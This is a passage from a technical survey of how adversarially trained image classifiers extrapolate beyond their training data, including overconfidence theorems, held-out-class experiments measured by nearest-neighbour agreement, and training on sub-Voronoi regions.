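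3. In that last piece, the score of class $k$ is $\alpha\langle v_k,x\rangle + a_k$, where the vector $v_k$ and the number $a_k$ are fixed. The class with the largest $\langle v_k,x\rangle$ pulls away from every other class at a constant rate.
4. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, depends only on the differences between scores. As those differences grow without limit, the leading class's probability tends to 1.

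The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, as well as average and max pooling. It requires that no two classes have the same vector $v_k$ in any piece, so ties occur only along a negligible set of directions. It also requires an unbounded input space, which images don't have because pixel values have a maximum. A common way to reduce overconfidence is to divide all the scores by a constant before applying the softmax. This slows the approach to certainty but doesn't prevent it.

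The three training points from the previous section, with class A at −2 and 10 and class B at 0, show why ball constraints don't prevent it either. Let the score of A minus the score of B be

$$g(x) = \max(-0.4x-0.4,\; 2x-10).$$

A small ReLU network can compute this function. Its label changes at −1 and 5, the same points where the nearest-neighbour label changes, and it is robust at all three points for any radius below 1. The probability it assigns to A is 88% at 6, 99.995% at 10, and about $1 - 10^{-13}$ at 20.

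Subtracting $4\max(0,x-12)$ from $g$ changes nothing inside the balls, because the rightmost one ends at 11. But the score difference now starts to fall at 12 and reaches zero at 19, and beyond that the network's confidence in B keeps increasing. Both networks meet the same robustness requirement and have the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues describe, but in different classes.

Their theorem holds for any weights that meet its conditions, regardless of how the network was trained. Adversarial training changes the weights but leaves the network piecewise affine. The theorem would fail to apply only if at least two classes had identical vectors $v_k$ in an outer piece, and requiring consistent predictions inside bounded balls doesn't force that. Even a constraint that covered every possible image would apply only to a bounded region.

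Hein and colleagues tested the prediction by multiplying images of uniform random noise until the network reached 99.9% confidence. With standard training, the median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Networks that they trained for low confidence on noise also reached 99.9%, though the median factor for MNIST rose to $3\times10^{15}$. Most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images, but when they projected them back into the allowed range, the standard CIFAR-10 network still had more than 95% confidence on 99.9% of them. At a factor of 8.1, this projection sets about 88% of the pixel values to their maximum, so these images are mostly white.

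Other architectures can behave differently. Hein and colleagues also analyse networks whose scores are weighted sums of Gaussian bumps centred on the training examples. Far from every example, all the scores approach zero and the probabilities become nearly equal. The largest score can still belong to the class of the nearest example, so the classifier can return that example's label with very low confidence.

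The theorem also doesn't cover networks with layer normalization, a common component of transformers. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, so multiplying all the values by 100 leaves the result almost unchanged. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) studies infinitely wide networks trained to convergence with squared loss. It proves that a single such layer keeps the output, averaged over random starting weights, within a finite bound for every input. Without one, some training sets make the average output grow without limit. But bounded scores don't guarantee low confidence, because with two classes, a gap of 10 between the scores gives the higher-scoring class a probability of 99.995%.

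### Straight lines beyond the data

Because a network has finitely many affine pieces, its scores eventually change linearly along a ray, but this could happen only extremely far from the data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that it can happen quickly. For an input at distance $t$ in direction $v$, a further step $h$ changes the output by approximately $\beta_v h$, where the slope $\beta_v$ is constant for that direction. The error in the slope shrinks in proportion to $1/t$.

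The proof covers two-layer ReLU networks trained with squared loss, in the idealized case of infinite width and infinitesimal gradient descent steps. In experiments with ordinary finite networks, a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in predictions outside the training range, so the networks failed to continue quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They continued linear functions if the training data covered all directions, but made much larger errors if some coordinates were always positive or always the same.

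These experiments used regression networks, but a similar limit applies to classifiers. If the scores of $K$ classes are straight lines along a ray, the predicted label can change at most $K-1$ times on it. After the last change, the classifier assigns every further point on the ray to the same known class.

Yang and colleagues contrast linear extrapolation with the nearest-neighbour labels that their robust networks often returned. The two are compatible, however. The squared distance from $x$ to a training example $x_i$ is

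$$\|x-x_i\|^2 = \|x\|^2 - \left(2\langle x,x_i\rangle - \|x_i\|^2\right),$$

so the nearest example is the one with the largest value in the brackets, which is affine in $x$. If each class's score is the largest such value among its examples, the classifier returns the nearest-neighbour label everywhere. A ReLU network can compute these maxima, and the function $g$ above is this formula divided by 10. Linear extrapolation therefore doesn't determine whether distant labels match the nearest example.

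Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, say that a network extrapolates by extending its outermost affine piece. When they trained a ReLU network on $x^2$ between −3 and 3, its output beyond 3 roughly followed the tangent at 3, $6x-9$. At 6 that line gives 27 instead of 36. They found that the outputs of networks with GELU units, a smooth alternative to ReLUs common in transformers, usually also grow without limit in both directions.

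Rocha and colleagues give two conditions for correct extrapolation. The network must be able to represent the target function exactly, and the training data must determine which of the functions it can represent is the right one. For example, a ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but training data covering only three of them doesn't determine the other forty-seven.

A network can represent nearest-neighbour labelling, but the norm balls don't determine whether it uses that labelling. The network's outermost piece may not even touch a training ball, as in the version with an extra bend at 12.

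### Reversion to a constant answer

Overconfidence at infinity might suggest that networks become more confident as inputs become less familiar. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, report the opposite tendency. As inputs differed more from the training data, predictions often moved towards the best constant answer, the single output that minimizes average training loss when the network ignores its input:

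$$f^*_{\mathrm{constant}} = \arg\min_{f}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(f,y_i).$$

With cross-entropy loss, this answer matches the label frequencies in the training data, so for CIFAR-10 it gives each class a probability of 10%.

Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, including corrupted CIFAR-10 images, sketches of ImageNet classes and product reviews. They measured how unfamiliar the new inputs were by training a small model to distinguish them from the training data. They compared this model's score with the distance between the main network's predictions and the best constant answer. The trend was similar for three loss functions and for convolutional networks and transformers, but it didn't hold for adversarial inputs.

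Kang and colleagues attribute the trend to how features line up with the main directions of the network's weight matrices. Features from unfamiliar inputs line up less well than those from training inputs, so their signal weakens from layer to layer until the biases, which are constants added at each layer, dominate the output. When Kang and colleagues set the features at a late layer to zero, the remaining constants produced approximately the best constant answer. They support this explanation theoretically for simplified ReLU networks, in which training favours weight matrices with few important directions.

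Whether a network's constant answer is a refusal depends on how it was trained. Kang and colleagues also trained networks to predict rewards of +1 for a correct CIFAR-10 label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A label guessed without looking at the image has an expected reward of $0.1 - 3.6 = -3.5$, so abstaining is better. These networks abstained more often as the images became noisier. Standard classifiers almost never abstained, because abstaining is never the correct class in their training data.

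A network can show both reversion and overconfidence because they involve different changes to the input. Rotating a digit or replacing a photograph with a sketch changes the direction of the input vector but keeps its pixel values in range. The ray in the overconfidence theorem keeps the direction fixed and increases the length without limit.

In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by $\alpha > 0$ multiplies every score by $\alpha$. Suppose an unfamiliar image produces such weak features that the scores of two classes differ by only 0.1. The network then gives the leading class a probability of 52.5%. Multiplying the image by 100 raises the difference to 10 and the probability to 99.995%. If the network has biases, they stay fixed while the other terms grow, so they matter less as the input is scaled up.

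Real images leave little room for such scaling. A CIFAR-sized grey image with all values at 0.5 has an $\ell_2$ length of 27.7, and a white one has a length of 55.4, so the grey image can only be doubled before its pixel values leave the allowed range.

Rocha and colleagues also reconcile the two results, partly by noting that softmax probabilities can't diverge. But these probabilities can still approach 1, so this doesn't prevent overconfidence. The difference between moving along a ray and changing the content of an image matters more.

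Measurements by Hein and colleagues show how incomplete reversion can be. Their standard CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 94.9% on CIFAR-10 test images, 80.0% on house numbers and 82.5% on smoothed noise. Confidence was lower on the unfamiliar inputs, consistent with reversion, but still far above the 10% of a uniform prediction over ten classes. An attack on the noise images then raised average confidence to almost 100%.

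### The bias of adversarial training itself

None of these extrapolation experiments used networks trained to keep their predictions constant within balls around the data. The overconfidence theorem still applies to such networks. They may not extrapolate linearly at the rate Xu and colleagues prove, since that proof assumes squared loss on unperturbed examples. Whether adversarial training strengthens or weakens reversion is an empirical question.

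For linear classifiers, theory does show how adversarial training can change distant labels. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* includes an example with two points of the positive class, at $(1/2,1/4)$ and $(1/2,1/2)$, and an $\ell_\infty$ radius of $c=1/4$. The boundary must pass through the origin, so adding the mirror images of both points as a negative class doesn't change the solution. Under attack, the score of a positive point $x$ in direction $w$ can fall to

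$$\langle w,x\rangle - c\|w\|_1,$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of $w$'s coordinates. Standard training tends towards the direction $(2,1)$. Adversarial training tends towards $(1,0)$, because the penalty cancels the benefit of using the second coordinate at the point closer to the boundary. This rotates the boundary by about 27 degrees and changes the label throughout a wedge that extends to infinity.

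In this example the change reduces agreement with the nearest neighbour. The training point closest to $(-1,3)$ is positive, and the standard classifier labels $(-1,3)$ positive, but the robust one labels it negative. The same disagreement occurs throughout the wedge under $\ell_2$ distance. Robustness within balls therefore doesn't always lead to nearest-neighbour labels, even when the classifier labels all its training data correctly.

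With $\ell_2$ balls, the penalty would be $c\|w\|_2$, which depends only on the length of $w$, so the best direction would not rotate. Lyu and Zhu (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, similarly prove that adversarially trained deep linear networks tend towards the direction with the largest margin on the original data. They extend the margin analysis to certain nonlinear networks, but a margin measures the distance between the boundary and the training examples, so it doesn't determine the labels far from those examples.

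Even in the linear case, training may stop well before it reaches the limiting direction. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* proves that gradient descent converges for any constant step size, but in the two-point example the distance to the limiting direction shrinks only as $\ln\ln t/\ln t$ after $t$ steps. This ratio is about 0.19 after a million steps, while the standard and robust directions are 0.46 apart.

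## Experiments that hold out a class

Theory does not determine how a robust classifier labels inputs far from its training data, so experimenters have to measure this. Yang and colleagues ran the central experiment, first posted in 2020 and published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2023. They removed one class from the training data, trained networks on the remaining classes, and compared the networks' labels for images of the missing class with the labels of the nearest training images.

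### How the experiment works

One run on CIFAR-10 goes like this:

1. Choose a class, such as trucks, and remove all its images from the training set.
2. Train one network in the standard way and another for robustness, for example using TRADES with an $\ell_2$ radius of 4. Each network can now return only nine labels.
3. For every truck image, find the closest remaining training image and note its label.
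4. Give the truck images to both networks and count how often each returns the label from step 3.

The share of matches is the network's NCG accuracy. For $m$ images $x_1,\dots,x_m$ of the missing class,

$$\mathrm{NCG}(f) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_j) = y_{n(j)}\right],\qquad n(j) = \arg\min_i \|x_j - x_i\|,$$

where $x_i$ runs over the training images, $y_i$ is the label of $x_i$, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

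Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment holding out different classes and using several image collections, including ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes of larger photographs. They also applied the measure to corrupted images and to networks trained to keep their predictions constant within regions of other shapes.

The experiments measured distance in both pixel space and feature space. In pixel space, the nearest-neighbour labels depend only on the images, so networks trained with and without robustness are compared against the same labels. In feature space, each image is represented by numbers that a network computes from it, which can place pictures with similar content closer together than they are in pixel space. For instance, shifting a finely striped picture sideways by one pixel can change almost every pixel value without changing what the picture shows. But the nearest-neighbour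 labels then depend on the network that computed the features, and another network could produce different labels.

### A small example

Suppose that images have only two pixels, and that the training set contains a cat at (0.2, 0.2), a dog at (0.8, 0.2) and a ship at (0.5, 0.9). Four truck images arrive, and two networks label them:

| Truck image | Distance to cat | Distance to dog | Distance to ship | Nearest label | Network 1 | Network 2 |
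|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.54 | cat | cat | cat |
| (0.7, 0.4) | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.54 | dog | cat | dog |
| (0.5, 0.6) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | ship | ship | ship |
| (0.4, 0.8) | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.14 | ship | dog | cat |

Network 1 matches the nearest label on two of the four images, so its NCG accuracy is 0.5. Network 2 matches it on three and scores 0.75. By human judgement, both networks misclassify every image.

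A network that always answers "ship" would also score 0.5, because half of the nearest labels are "ship". Guessing evenly among the three labels would score 0.33 on average. An NCG accuracy above even guessing can therefore arise without any tendency to follow the nearest neighbour from image to image. If label $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of a network's predictions and a share $q_k$ of the nearest-neighbour labels, and the two are otherwise unrelated, the expected agreement is

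$$\sum_k p_k q_k.$$

With nine equally common labels, the agreement expected by chance is 11%. If two labels each account for 40% of both the predictions and the nearest neighbours, and the other seven share the rest equally, it rises to 33%.

Pixel distance can easily favour a few labels in this way. If each image is a vector of differences from the average image, an unseen image might have length 12 and a plain training picture of pale sky length 6. If the two are uncorrelated, they are $\sqrt{144+36} = 13.4$ apart. A training picture with more contrast might have length 14 and a cosine similarity of 0.4 with the unseen image, which puts it 14.3 away. The sky is nearer even though it shares no pattern with the unseen image, so a class with many plain pictures can supply more than its share of nearest neighbours.

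### Agreement with and without robust training

Yang and colleagues found that robust networks had consistently higher NCG accuracy than standard ones. On CIFAR-10 in pixel space, NCG accuracy was 0.24 with standard training and 0.37 with TRADES at radius 4. On ImageNet-100, the corresponding figures were 0.04 and 0.06.

All four rates of agreement with the nearest neighbour, including those for standard training, exceed what uniform guessing would give, which is about 0.11 with nine labels and 0.01 with 99. Robust training makes agreement about 1.5 times as frequent on both collections, although rounding makes the ratio for ImageNet-100 uncertain. The gain is 13 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and only about 2 on ImageNet-100.

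Results also varied widely with the held-out class, which matters more than the limited number of images. If the images are independent, an NCG accuracy of 0.24 measured on 1,000 images from one class has a standard error of about 0.014, much smaller than the difference of 0.13. But CIFAR-10 has only ten classes to hold out, and testing on another thousand truck images would provide little information about what happens when frogs are held out.

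This variation arises partly because some missing classes are closely related to a known class. If a network labels 80% of trucks as cars, but the nearest training image is a car for only 20% of them, the two labels can match for at most 40% of the trucks. These are the 20% whose nearest neighbour is a car and the 20% that the network labels as something else. Most people would probably find "car" a more sensible label for a truck than "ship", even when the nearest picture shows a ship. A low NCG accuracy can therefore mean that a network has responded to the content of the picture rather than to its raw pixel values.

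Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with DenseNets, convolutional networks in which each layer directly receives the outputs of earlier layers, and again found higher agreement after robust training. The result is therefore less likely to depend on one network design, although DenseNets are still convolutional. Nobody appears to have published a replication on newer architectures such as vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare them with one another.

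The closest work on such architectures is *Zero-shot generalization across architectures for visual classification* (2024), which tests whether networks, including vision transformers, separate classes that they never saw in training. It groups the networks' internal features into clusters and calculates how well the clusters match the true classes. For most of the models, the match was best at an intermediate layer rather than the last one. This doesn't measure NCG accuracy, which depends on the final label. A network could put all trucks in one tight cluster and still label every one of them a car, whatever their nearest neighbours were.

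### Are the unseen images inside the balls?

A robust network could agree with the nearest neighbour simply because an unseen image lies so close to a training image that the prediction can't change between them. Yang and colleagues checked for this by comparing the distance from an unseen image to its nearest training image with the training image's empirical robust radius.

If an unseen-class image is 9 away from the nearest training image, and an attack changes the model's prediction on that training image at a distance of 3, robustness around the training image doesn't determine how the model labels the unseen-class image. In 186 of 190 models, fewer than 2% of the unseen-class images lay within the empirical robust radius of their nearest training example. The empirical radius is an upper bound on the true radius, so this percentage can only overstate the share of images that the true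 radius covers.

For CIFAR-10, this check practically rules out the trivial explanation. Fewer than 2% of the images lie within the radius, so they can account for less than 2 percentage points of a network's agreement, and robust training raised agreement by 13 points. The check is less decisive for ImageNet-100, where the gain was about 2 points. The share of images within the radius may have been far below 2%, but the 2% limit alone doesn't rule out the trivial explanation.

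Robust training therefore changes how a classifier labels images outside the norm balls, as Yang and colleagues conclude. Like images from unseen classes, ordinary CIFAR-10 test images lie well outside balls of radius 4, at an average distance of 9.21 from the nearest training image. The experiment with missing classes shows that robust training also affects images for which none of the classifier's labels is correct.

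A constraint inside balls could have this effect for a geometric reason. Suppose two training images with different labels are 9.2 apart. Balls of radius 4 around them leave a gap of 1.2 on the line between them, so a network that gives every point in each ball the same label as the image at its centre must change its label within 0.6 of the midpoint. With radius 2, the gap would be 5.2. The nearest-neighbour boundary is the flat surface through the midpoint at right angles to the line, so the larger radius forces the network's boundary close to it on that line.

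An unseen image usually lies far from that line. If it is 9.2 from both training images, the three form an equilateral triangle, and the unseen image is 8 from the midpoint. The balls don't determine how the network's boundary continues over that distance. If the boundary continues straight and at right angles to the line, it stays close to the nearest-neighbour boundary. If it passes through the midpoint but tilts by 10 degrees, the two boundaries are 1.4 apart at a distance of 8 from the line, and the network and the nearest-neighbour rule label images between them differently. A network's tendency to continue boundaries in a particular direction could therefore produce the kind of partial agreement the experiment found. This example has only two training images, whereas a real network has to fit tens of thousands at once.

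### Agreement falls with distance

Yang and colleagues also found that NCG accuracy on unseen images fell as their distance from the training data grew.

One would expect this if the influence of the training balls faded gradually outside them. But the reference label also becomes less meaningful with distance. Suppose an unseen image is 9.0 from the nearest dog and 9.1 from the nearest cat, and the dog and cat are 12 apart. Moving the image 0.12 towards the cat then makes the cat nearer. A network could follow the nearest-neighbour boundary closely and still disagree with the nearest label on such an image. An unseen image that is 3 from a dog and 9 from any other class has a much more stable label. Comparing images with similar gaps between the distances to the nearest and second-nearest classes would help to distinguish fading influence from near-ties.

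### Do robust networks resemble a nearest-neighbour classifier?

Yang and colleagues conclude from these results that robust networks "resemble a nearest neighbor classifier" on OOD data. Their figures better support the weaker claim that robust networks agree with the nearest neighbour more often than standard networks do. The TRADES networks still disagreed with it on 63% of unseen-class images on CIFAR-10 and 94% on ImageNet-100.

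A network that used the nearest-neighbour label on a share $s$ of unseen images, and otherwise agreed with it as often as a standard network does, would have an NCG accuracy of $s + 0.24(1-s)$ on CIFAR-10. This matches the measured 0.37 when $s$ is about 0.17. The same calculation for ImageNet-100 gives a share of about 0.02. Real networks don't switch between two rules, but the calculation shows how far the measured agreement is from that of a nearest-neighbour classifier.

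A useful CIFAR-10 network also could not follow the nearest neighbour on familiar classes, because a nearest-neighbour classifier using pixel distance labels only about 35% of test images correctly. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues labelled 87.3% correctly. The two classifiers would agree on at most about 48% of test images, if both were right on all of the 35% and they made the same mistake on every image the network got wrong. They would agree on at least about 22%. An NCG accuracy of 37% on a missing class falls inside that range, so it need not mean that a network follows its nearest neighbours more closely on unseen classes than on ordinary test images. The range is wider for less accurate networks, and robust networks trained with large radii are usually less accurate.

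The robust networks of Yang and colleagues were less accurate on known classes than the standard ones, which offers another possible explanation for the gain. A network that has to ignore changes of size 4 may lose fine details and rely more on broad areas of colour and brightness, which also dominate pixel distance. Its labels would then match the nearest neighbour more often, even if the network had not moved its boundaries towards the midpoints between training examples. Comparing the robust networks with standard networks of equally low accuracy, or with standard networks trained on blurred images, would help to distinguish these explanations.

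Work on familiar classes gives more direct evidence of a difference. *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier* (Hagai and Weiss, 2024) compared TRADES with a classifier that returns the label of the closest training image. Across 135 two-class tasks from CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the nearest-neighbour classifier had the higher average accuracy under attack.

They also prove that, under reasonable assumptions, a nearest-neighbour classifier withstands any small perturbation of its training images. If the perturbation is smaller than half the distance to the closest training image with a different label, the nearest training image still has the original label. The classifier therefore doesn't need attacks during training or a radius chosen in advance.

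If TRADES networks drew the same boundaries as the nearest-neighbour classifier, the two would be equally accurate under attack, apart from measurement error. The accuracy gap that Hagai and Weiss found therefore means that the two classifiers' boundaries differ even around images of known classes. Their tasks held out no classes, so robust training could still bring the labels a network gives to distant inputs somewhat closer to those of the nearest neighbour.

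## Training for constant predictions in regions of other shapes

Robust networks might agree with the nearest neighbour more often if training required constant predictions as far as the midpoints between classes, not just within a ball of fixed radius. In *Close Category Generalization*, the first version of their paper on held-out classes, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) proposed training in sub-Voronoi regions, which extend to these midpoints. Other researchers have tried similar regions, or balls whose radius differs between examples, mainly to improve resistance to attack on known classes. Of the experiments below, only those of Yang and colleagues tested networks on images from unseen classes.

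### A region that reaches the midpoint

The sub-Voronoi region of a training example $x_i$ with label $y_i$ contains every input that is closer to $x_i$ than to any example with a different label:

$$V_i = \{x : \|x - x_i\| < \|x - x_j\| \text{ for every } j \text{ with } y_j \neq y_i\}.$$

On the line, class A has points at −2 and 10, and class B has a point at 0. The region of −2 is everything below −1, the region of 0 runs from −1 to 5, and the region of 10 is everything above 5. The right boundary has to lie at 5, where the last two regions meet.

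For any training set, an input whose nearest example is $x_i$ lies in $V_i$, so a classifier that keeps its label constant throughout every region must return the nearest-neighbour label everywhere, apart from ties. The nearest-neighbour classifier meets this requirement because regions of examples with different labels never overlap. But it mislabels most CIFAR-10 test images, so no accurate network can fully meet the requirement.

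*Measuring Adversarial Robustness Using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary* (Kim, Parviainen and Malde, 2020) proves a similar result for a measure of robustness. The attacker can move a training example by up to $\epsilon$, but the altered input must stay closer to that example than to any other. If $\epsilon$ is less than half the smallest distance between two examples, this is the ordinary attack within a ball. As $\epsilon$ grows without limit, the nearest-neighbour classifier becomes the only one with the best possible score on the training data, again apart from ties. Kim and colleagues infer that many defences with small radii push networks towards nearest-neighbour predictions close to the data without their designers knowing it. They illustrate the measure with points in two dimensions, not with images.

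A more recent measure leads to almost the same region. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, call a direction unsafe if moving far enough along it changes the true label. They estimate these directions from the training data, using the directions from an image to examples of other classes. The threat of a perturbation $\delta$ to an image $x$ is

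$$d(x,\delta) = \max_{u}\ \frac{\max(\langle \delta, u\rangle, 0)}{g(x,u)},$$

where $u$ runs over the unsafe directions and $g(x,u)$ is the distance from $x$ to the class boundary along $u$. If that boundary lies halfway to each example of another class, the perturbations with a threat below 1 fill exactly the sub-Voronoi region. On ImageNet, the threat was small for noise, blur and compression that changed pixel values a great deal, but large for perturbations that changed the class. Muthukumar and colleagues used the measure to evaluate existing robust classifiers, not to train new ones.

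### How much of the neighbourhood the balls cover

Before Yang and colleagues, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks on regions of this kind in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019). Their argument, first made in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018), assumes that the images of each class lie on a manifold, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. An attacker can start from any point on the surface, including images not in the training set, and move it by up to $\epsilon$. A robust classifier must therefore be correct throughout a tube of radius $\epsilon$ around the surface.

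Balls around the training examples cover only part of this tube. For $n$ examples on a $k$-dimensional manifold $\mathcal{M}$ in a $d$-dimensional space, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that the covered share is at most of the order

$$\left(\frac{2\pi}{d-k}\right)^{k/2}\frac{\epsilon^k\, n}{\mathrm{vol}_k(\mathcal{M})}.$$

With a fixed number of examples, the share of the tube that the balls fill tends to zero as $d-k$, the number of dimensions perpendicular to the surface, increases. One of the paper's test sets consists of two parallel squares, 20 units wide and 2 apart, with training examples on a grid of spacing $\sqrt{2}$. With ten dimensions perpendicular to each square, balls of radius 1 around the examples fill at most about 30% of the tube of radius 1 around the squares. With 500 such dimensions, they fill less than 1%.

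The nearest-neighbour rule can cover the tube with fewer examples than ball training. Suppose an attacker moves a point on one square by 0.5, straight towards the other square, and the training example closest to the starting point is $\delta$ away. The attacked point is then $\sqrt{\delta^2 + 0.25}$ from that example. A ball of radius 1 around the example contains the attacked point only if $\delta$ is at most 0.87. The nearest-neighbour rule labels the point correctly as long as the example is closer than the other square, which is 1.5 away, so $\delta$ can be almost 1.41. The examples can therefore be 1.63 times as far apart. For ten-dimensional surfaces, ball training would need about $1.63^{10} \approx 135$ times as many examples for the same guarantee. The general theorem gives a factor of at least the order of $2^{k/2}$.

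Khoury and Hadfield-Menell replace the norm ball in adversarial training with the Voronoi cell, which contains all points closer to one training example than to any other. In practice, they ignore the constraints set by examples of the same class, which turns the cell into a sub-Voronoi region. They also use only the ten nearest examples from each of the other classes, which leaves 90 constraints per image on CIFAR-10. For most norms, the attack used in training follows the gradient from the training image and stops when the next step would violate a constraint.

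Each network's score is its accuracy under attack, averaged over a range of attack sizes. On the squares with ten extra dimensions, Voronoi training scored 0.99 and ball training 0.94. With 500 extra dimensions, the scores were 0.92 and 0.87. The share of the tube inside the balls falls about fortyfold between these two settings, yet the score for ball training fell by only 0.07. The average includes small attacks, which are easier to withstand, but the score would probably have fallen more if the network behaved arbitrarily outside the balls.

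On MNIST, the Voronoi-trained network was about as robust as the network of Mądry and colleagues up to an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of 0.3, the radius used to train the latter. At 0.4, the Voronoi network labelled 76.3% of images correctly and the other network 2.6%. Their average scores were 0.81 and 0.67. Ball training with a radius of 0.4 and more epochs reached 0.76, so much of the Voronoi network's advantage came from training against larger perturbations. On CIFAR-10, both kinds of training scored 0.29, and the Voronoi network was less accurate on clean images but more robust to large perturbations. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used only two attacks, both of which follow the loss gradient. A network with uninformative gradients can withstand such attacks without being robust, so stronger attacks might give lower scores.

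These results concern a tube around the known classes. Images of unseen classes may lie far outside this tube, so covering it better does not necessarily improve how the classifier labels those images.

### A radius for each example

Another approach keeps the ball but varies its radius. Cheng, Lei and colleagues (2020) motivate this in *CAT* with two groups of points, each 1.75 from the correct straight boundary. Adversarial training finds a nearly optimal boundary when the radius is 1 but a distorted one when it is 4, which is too large for any boundary to keep every ball on the correct side.

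Customized adversarial training (CAT) starts with a radius of zero for every example. Each time an example comes up, the algorithm attacks it with a slightly larger radius, and adopts that radius if the attack fails. It also softens the target label as the radius grows, so training demands less confidence at larger distances. On CIFAR-10, one version of CAT correctly labelled 93.5% of clean images, 73.4% of images under one common attack and 61.9% under another. Varying the radius without softening the labels did not significantly improve accuracy under attack.

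CAT's radius depends on how far the current network can keep its prediction constant, not on the distance to another class. Cheng and colleagues also capped the radius at the usual 0.031. The method can therefore use a smaller radius for difficult examples, but it doesn't extend any class further into a wide gap between classes.

Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through Progressive Hardening*, vary the perturbation less directly, by stopping the attack when the altered image reaches a set level of difficulty. Training moves from easy examples to harder ones. This stabilizes training at large radii, where ordinary adversarial training can produce a network that always predicts the same class. *Taming the Long Tail* (2026) adapts perturbations to rebalance adversarial training when some classes have far fewer examples than others.

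### Approximating the sub-Voronoi region

Yang and colleagues use the TRADES loss but replace the ball with another region. After each step, the attack must project the altered image back into that region. For a ball, this only requires shortening the perturbation. A sub-Voronoi region, however, can have a flat side for every training example with a different label. With one class removed, CIFAR-10 has 45,000 training images, and 40,000 of them have a different label from any given image. Projecting exactly therefore means solving an optimization problem with 40,000 constraints. With ten attack steps per image and 70 passes through the data, training would require about 31 million such projections.

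They tried three cheaper regions:

- A subsampled region uses only some of the examples with other labels: 100 on MNIST, and 50 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Leaving out constraints can make the region far too large. If the sample for the point at 0 included 10 but not −2, the region would contain everything below 5, including the class A example at −2.
- An ellipsoid takes its axes from the main directions in which the 100 nearest examples with other labels vary. The algorithm finds the largest scale at which the ellipsoid contains no more than 5% of those examples, then halves it.
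- A ball with its own radius reaches halfway to the nearest example with another label, the largest radius that Chowdhury and Urner allow. During training, each radius starts at zero and grows, but shrinks again if predictions inside the ball vary too much. Yang and colleagues adapted these adjustments from the two 2020 methods above.

For the ellipsoid and the subsampled region, the projection is also approximate. The algorithm searches the straight line between the altered image and the training image for the point farthest from the training image that is still inside the region.

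A shrinkage factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 reduces the regions further, because a training set contains only some of the possible examples, and additional ones could only make the true regions smaller. But shrinking also reopens the gap between regions. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the exact region of 0 shrinks to between −0.5 and 2.5, and the region of 10 starts at 7.5. The boundary between 0 and 10 can then lie anywhere from 2.5 to 7.5.

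### Results on unseen classes

In the two-dimensional example where TRADES gave some unseen points the label of the wrong cluster, training on sub-Voronoi regions gave all of them their nearest-neighbour label. Yang and colleagues then tested the three approximations on images, holding out one class at a time (for CIFAR-100, one of its 20 broad classes). The table gives NCG accuracy in pixel space, followed by accuracy on test images of the known classes for two of the methods.

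| Held-out class | Standard | TRADES | Subsampled region | Ellipsoid | Ball with own radius | Test accuracy, TRADES | Test accuracy, subsampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0 | 0.390 | 0.485 | 0.474 | 0.476 | 0.510 | 0.956 | 0.981 |
| MNIST 1 | 0.273 | 0.528 | 0.376 | 0.425 | 0.338 | 0.974 | 0.981 |
| MNIST 4 | 0.760 | 0.810 | 0.827 | 0.820 | 0.795 | 0.987 | 0.983 |
| MNIST 5 | 0.505 | 0.618 | 0.628 | 0.629 | 0.625 | 0.987 | 0.982 |
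| MNIST 8 | 0.416 | 0.497 | 0.513 | 0.515 | 0.513 | 0.987 | 0.981 |
| MNIST 9 | 0.577 | 0.703 | 0.703 | 0.725 | 0.711 | 0.964 | 0.988 |
| CIFAR-10 airplane | 0.362 | 0.520 | 0.452 | 0.472 | 0.530 | 0.660 | 0.658 |
| CIFAR-10 deer | 0.222 | 0.355 | 0.417 | 0.409 | 0.317 | 0.643 | 0.482 |
| CIFAR-10 truck | 0.145 | 0.245 | 0.296 | 0.226 | 0.244 | 0.641 | 0.409 |
| CIFAR-100 aquatic mammals | 0.169 | 0.264 | 0.241 | 0.255 | 0.236 | 0.534 | 0.289 |
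| CIFAR-100 fruit and vegetables | 0.140 | 0.193 | 0.207 | 0.198 | 0.176 | 0.534 | 0.499 |
| CIFAR-100 large man-made outdoor things | 0.235 | 0.475 | 0.517 | 0.449 | 0.473 | 0.515 | 0.455 |

All three approximations gave higher NCG accuracy than standard training for every held-out class. None was consistently better than TRADES. Training with the subsampled region gave higher NCG accuracy than TRADES for seven classes, lower for four and the same for one, and the average difference was close to zero.

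Differences of one or two percentage points mean little here. In another comparison in the same paper, TRADES reached at most 0.333 with deer held out, but 0.355 in the table. If we ignore differences that small, the subsampled region did better than TRADES on deer, trucks and outdoor things, and worse on the digit one, airplanes and aquatic mammals.

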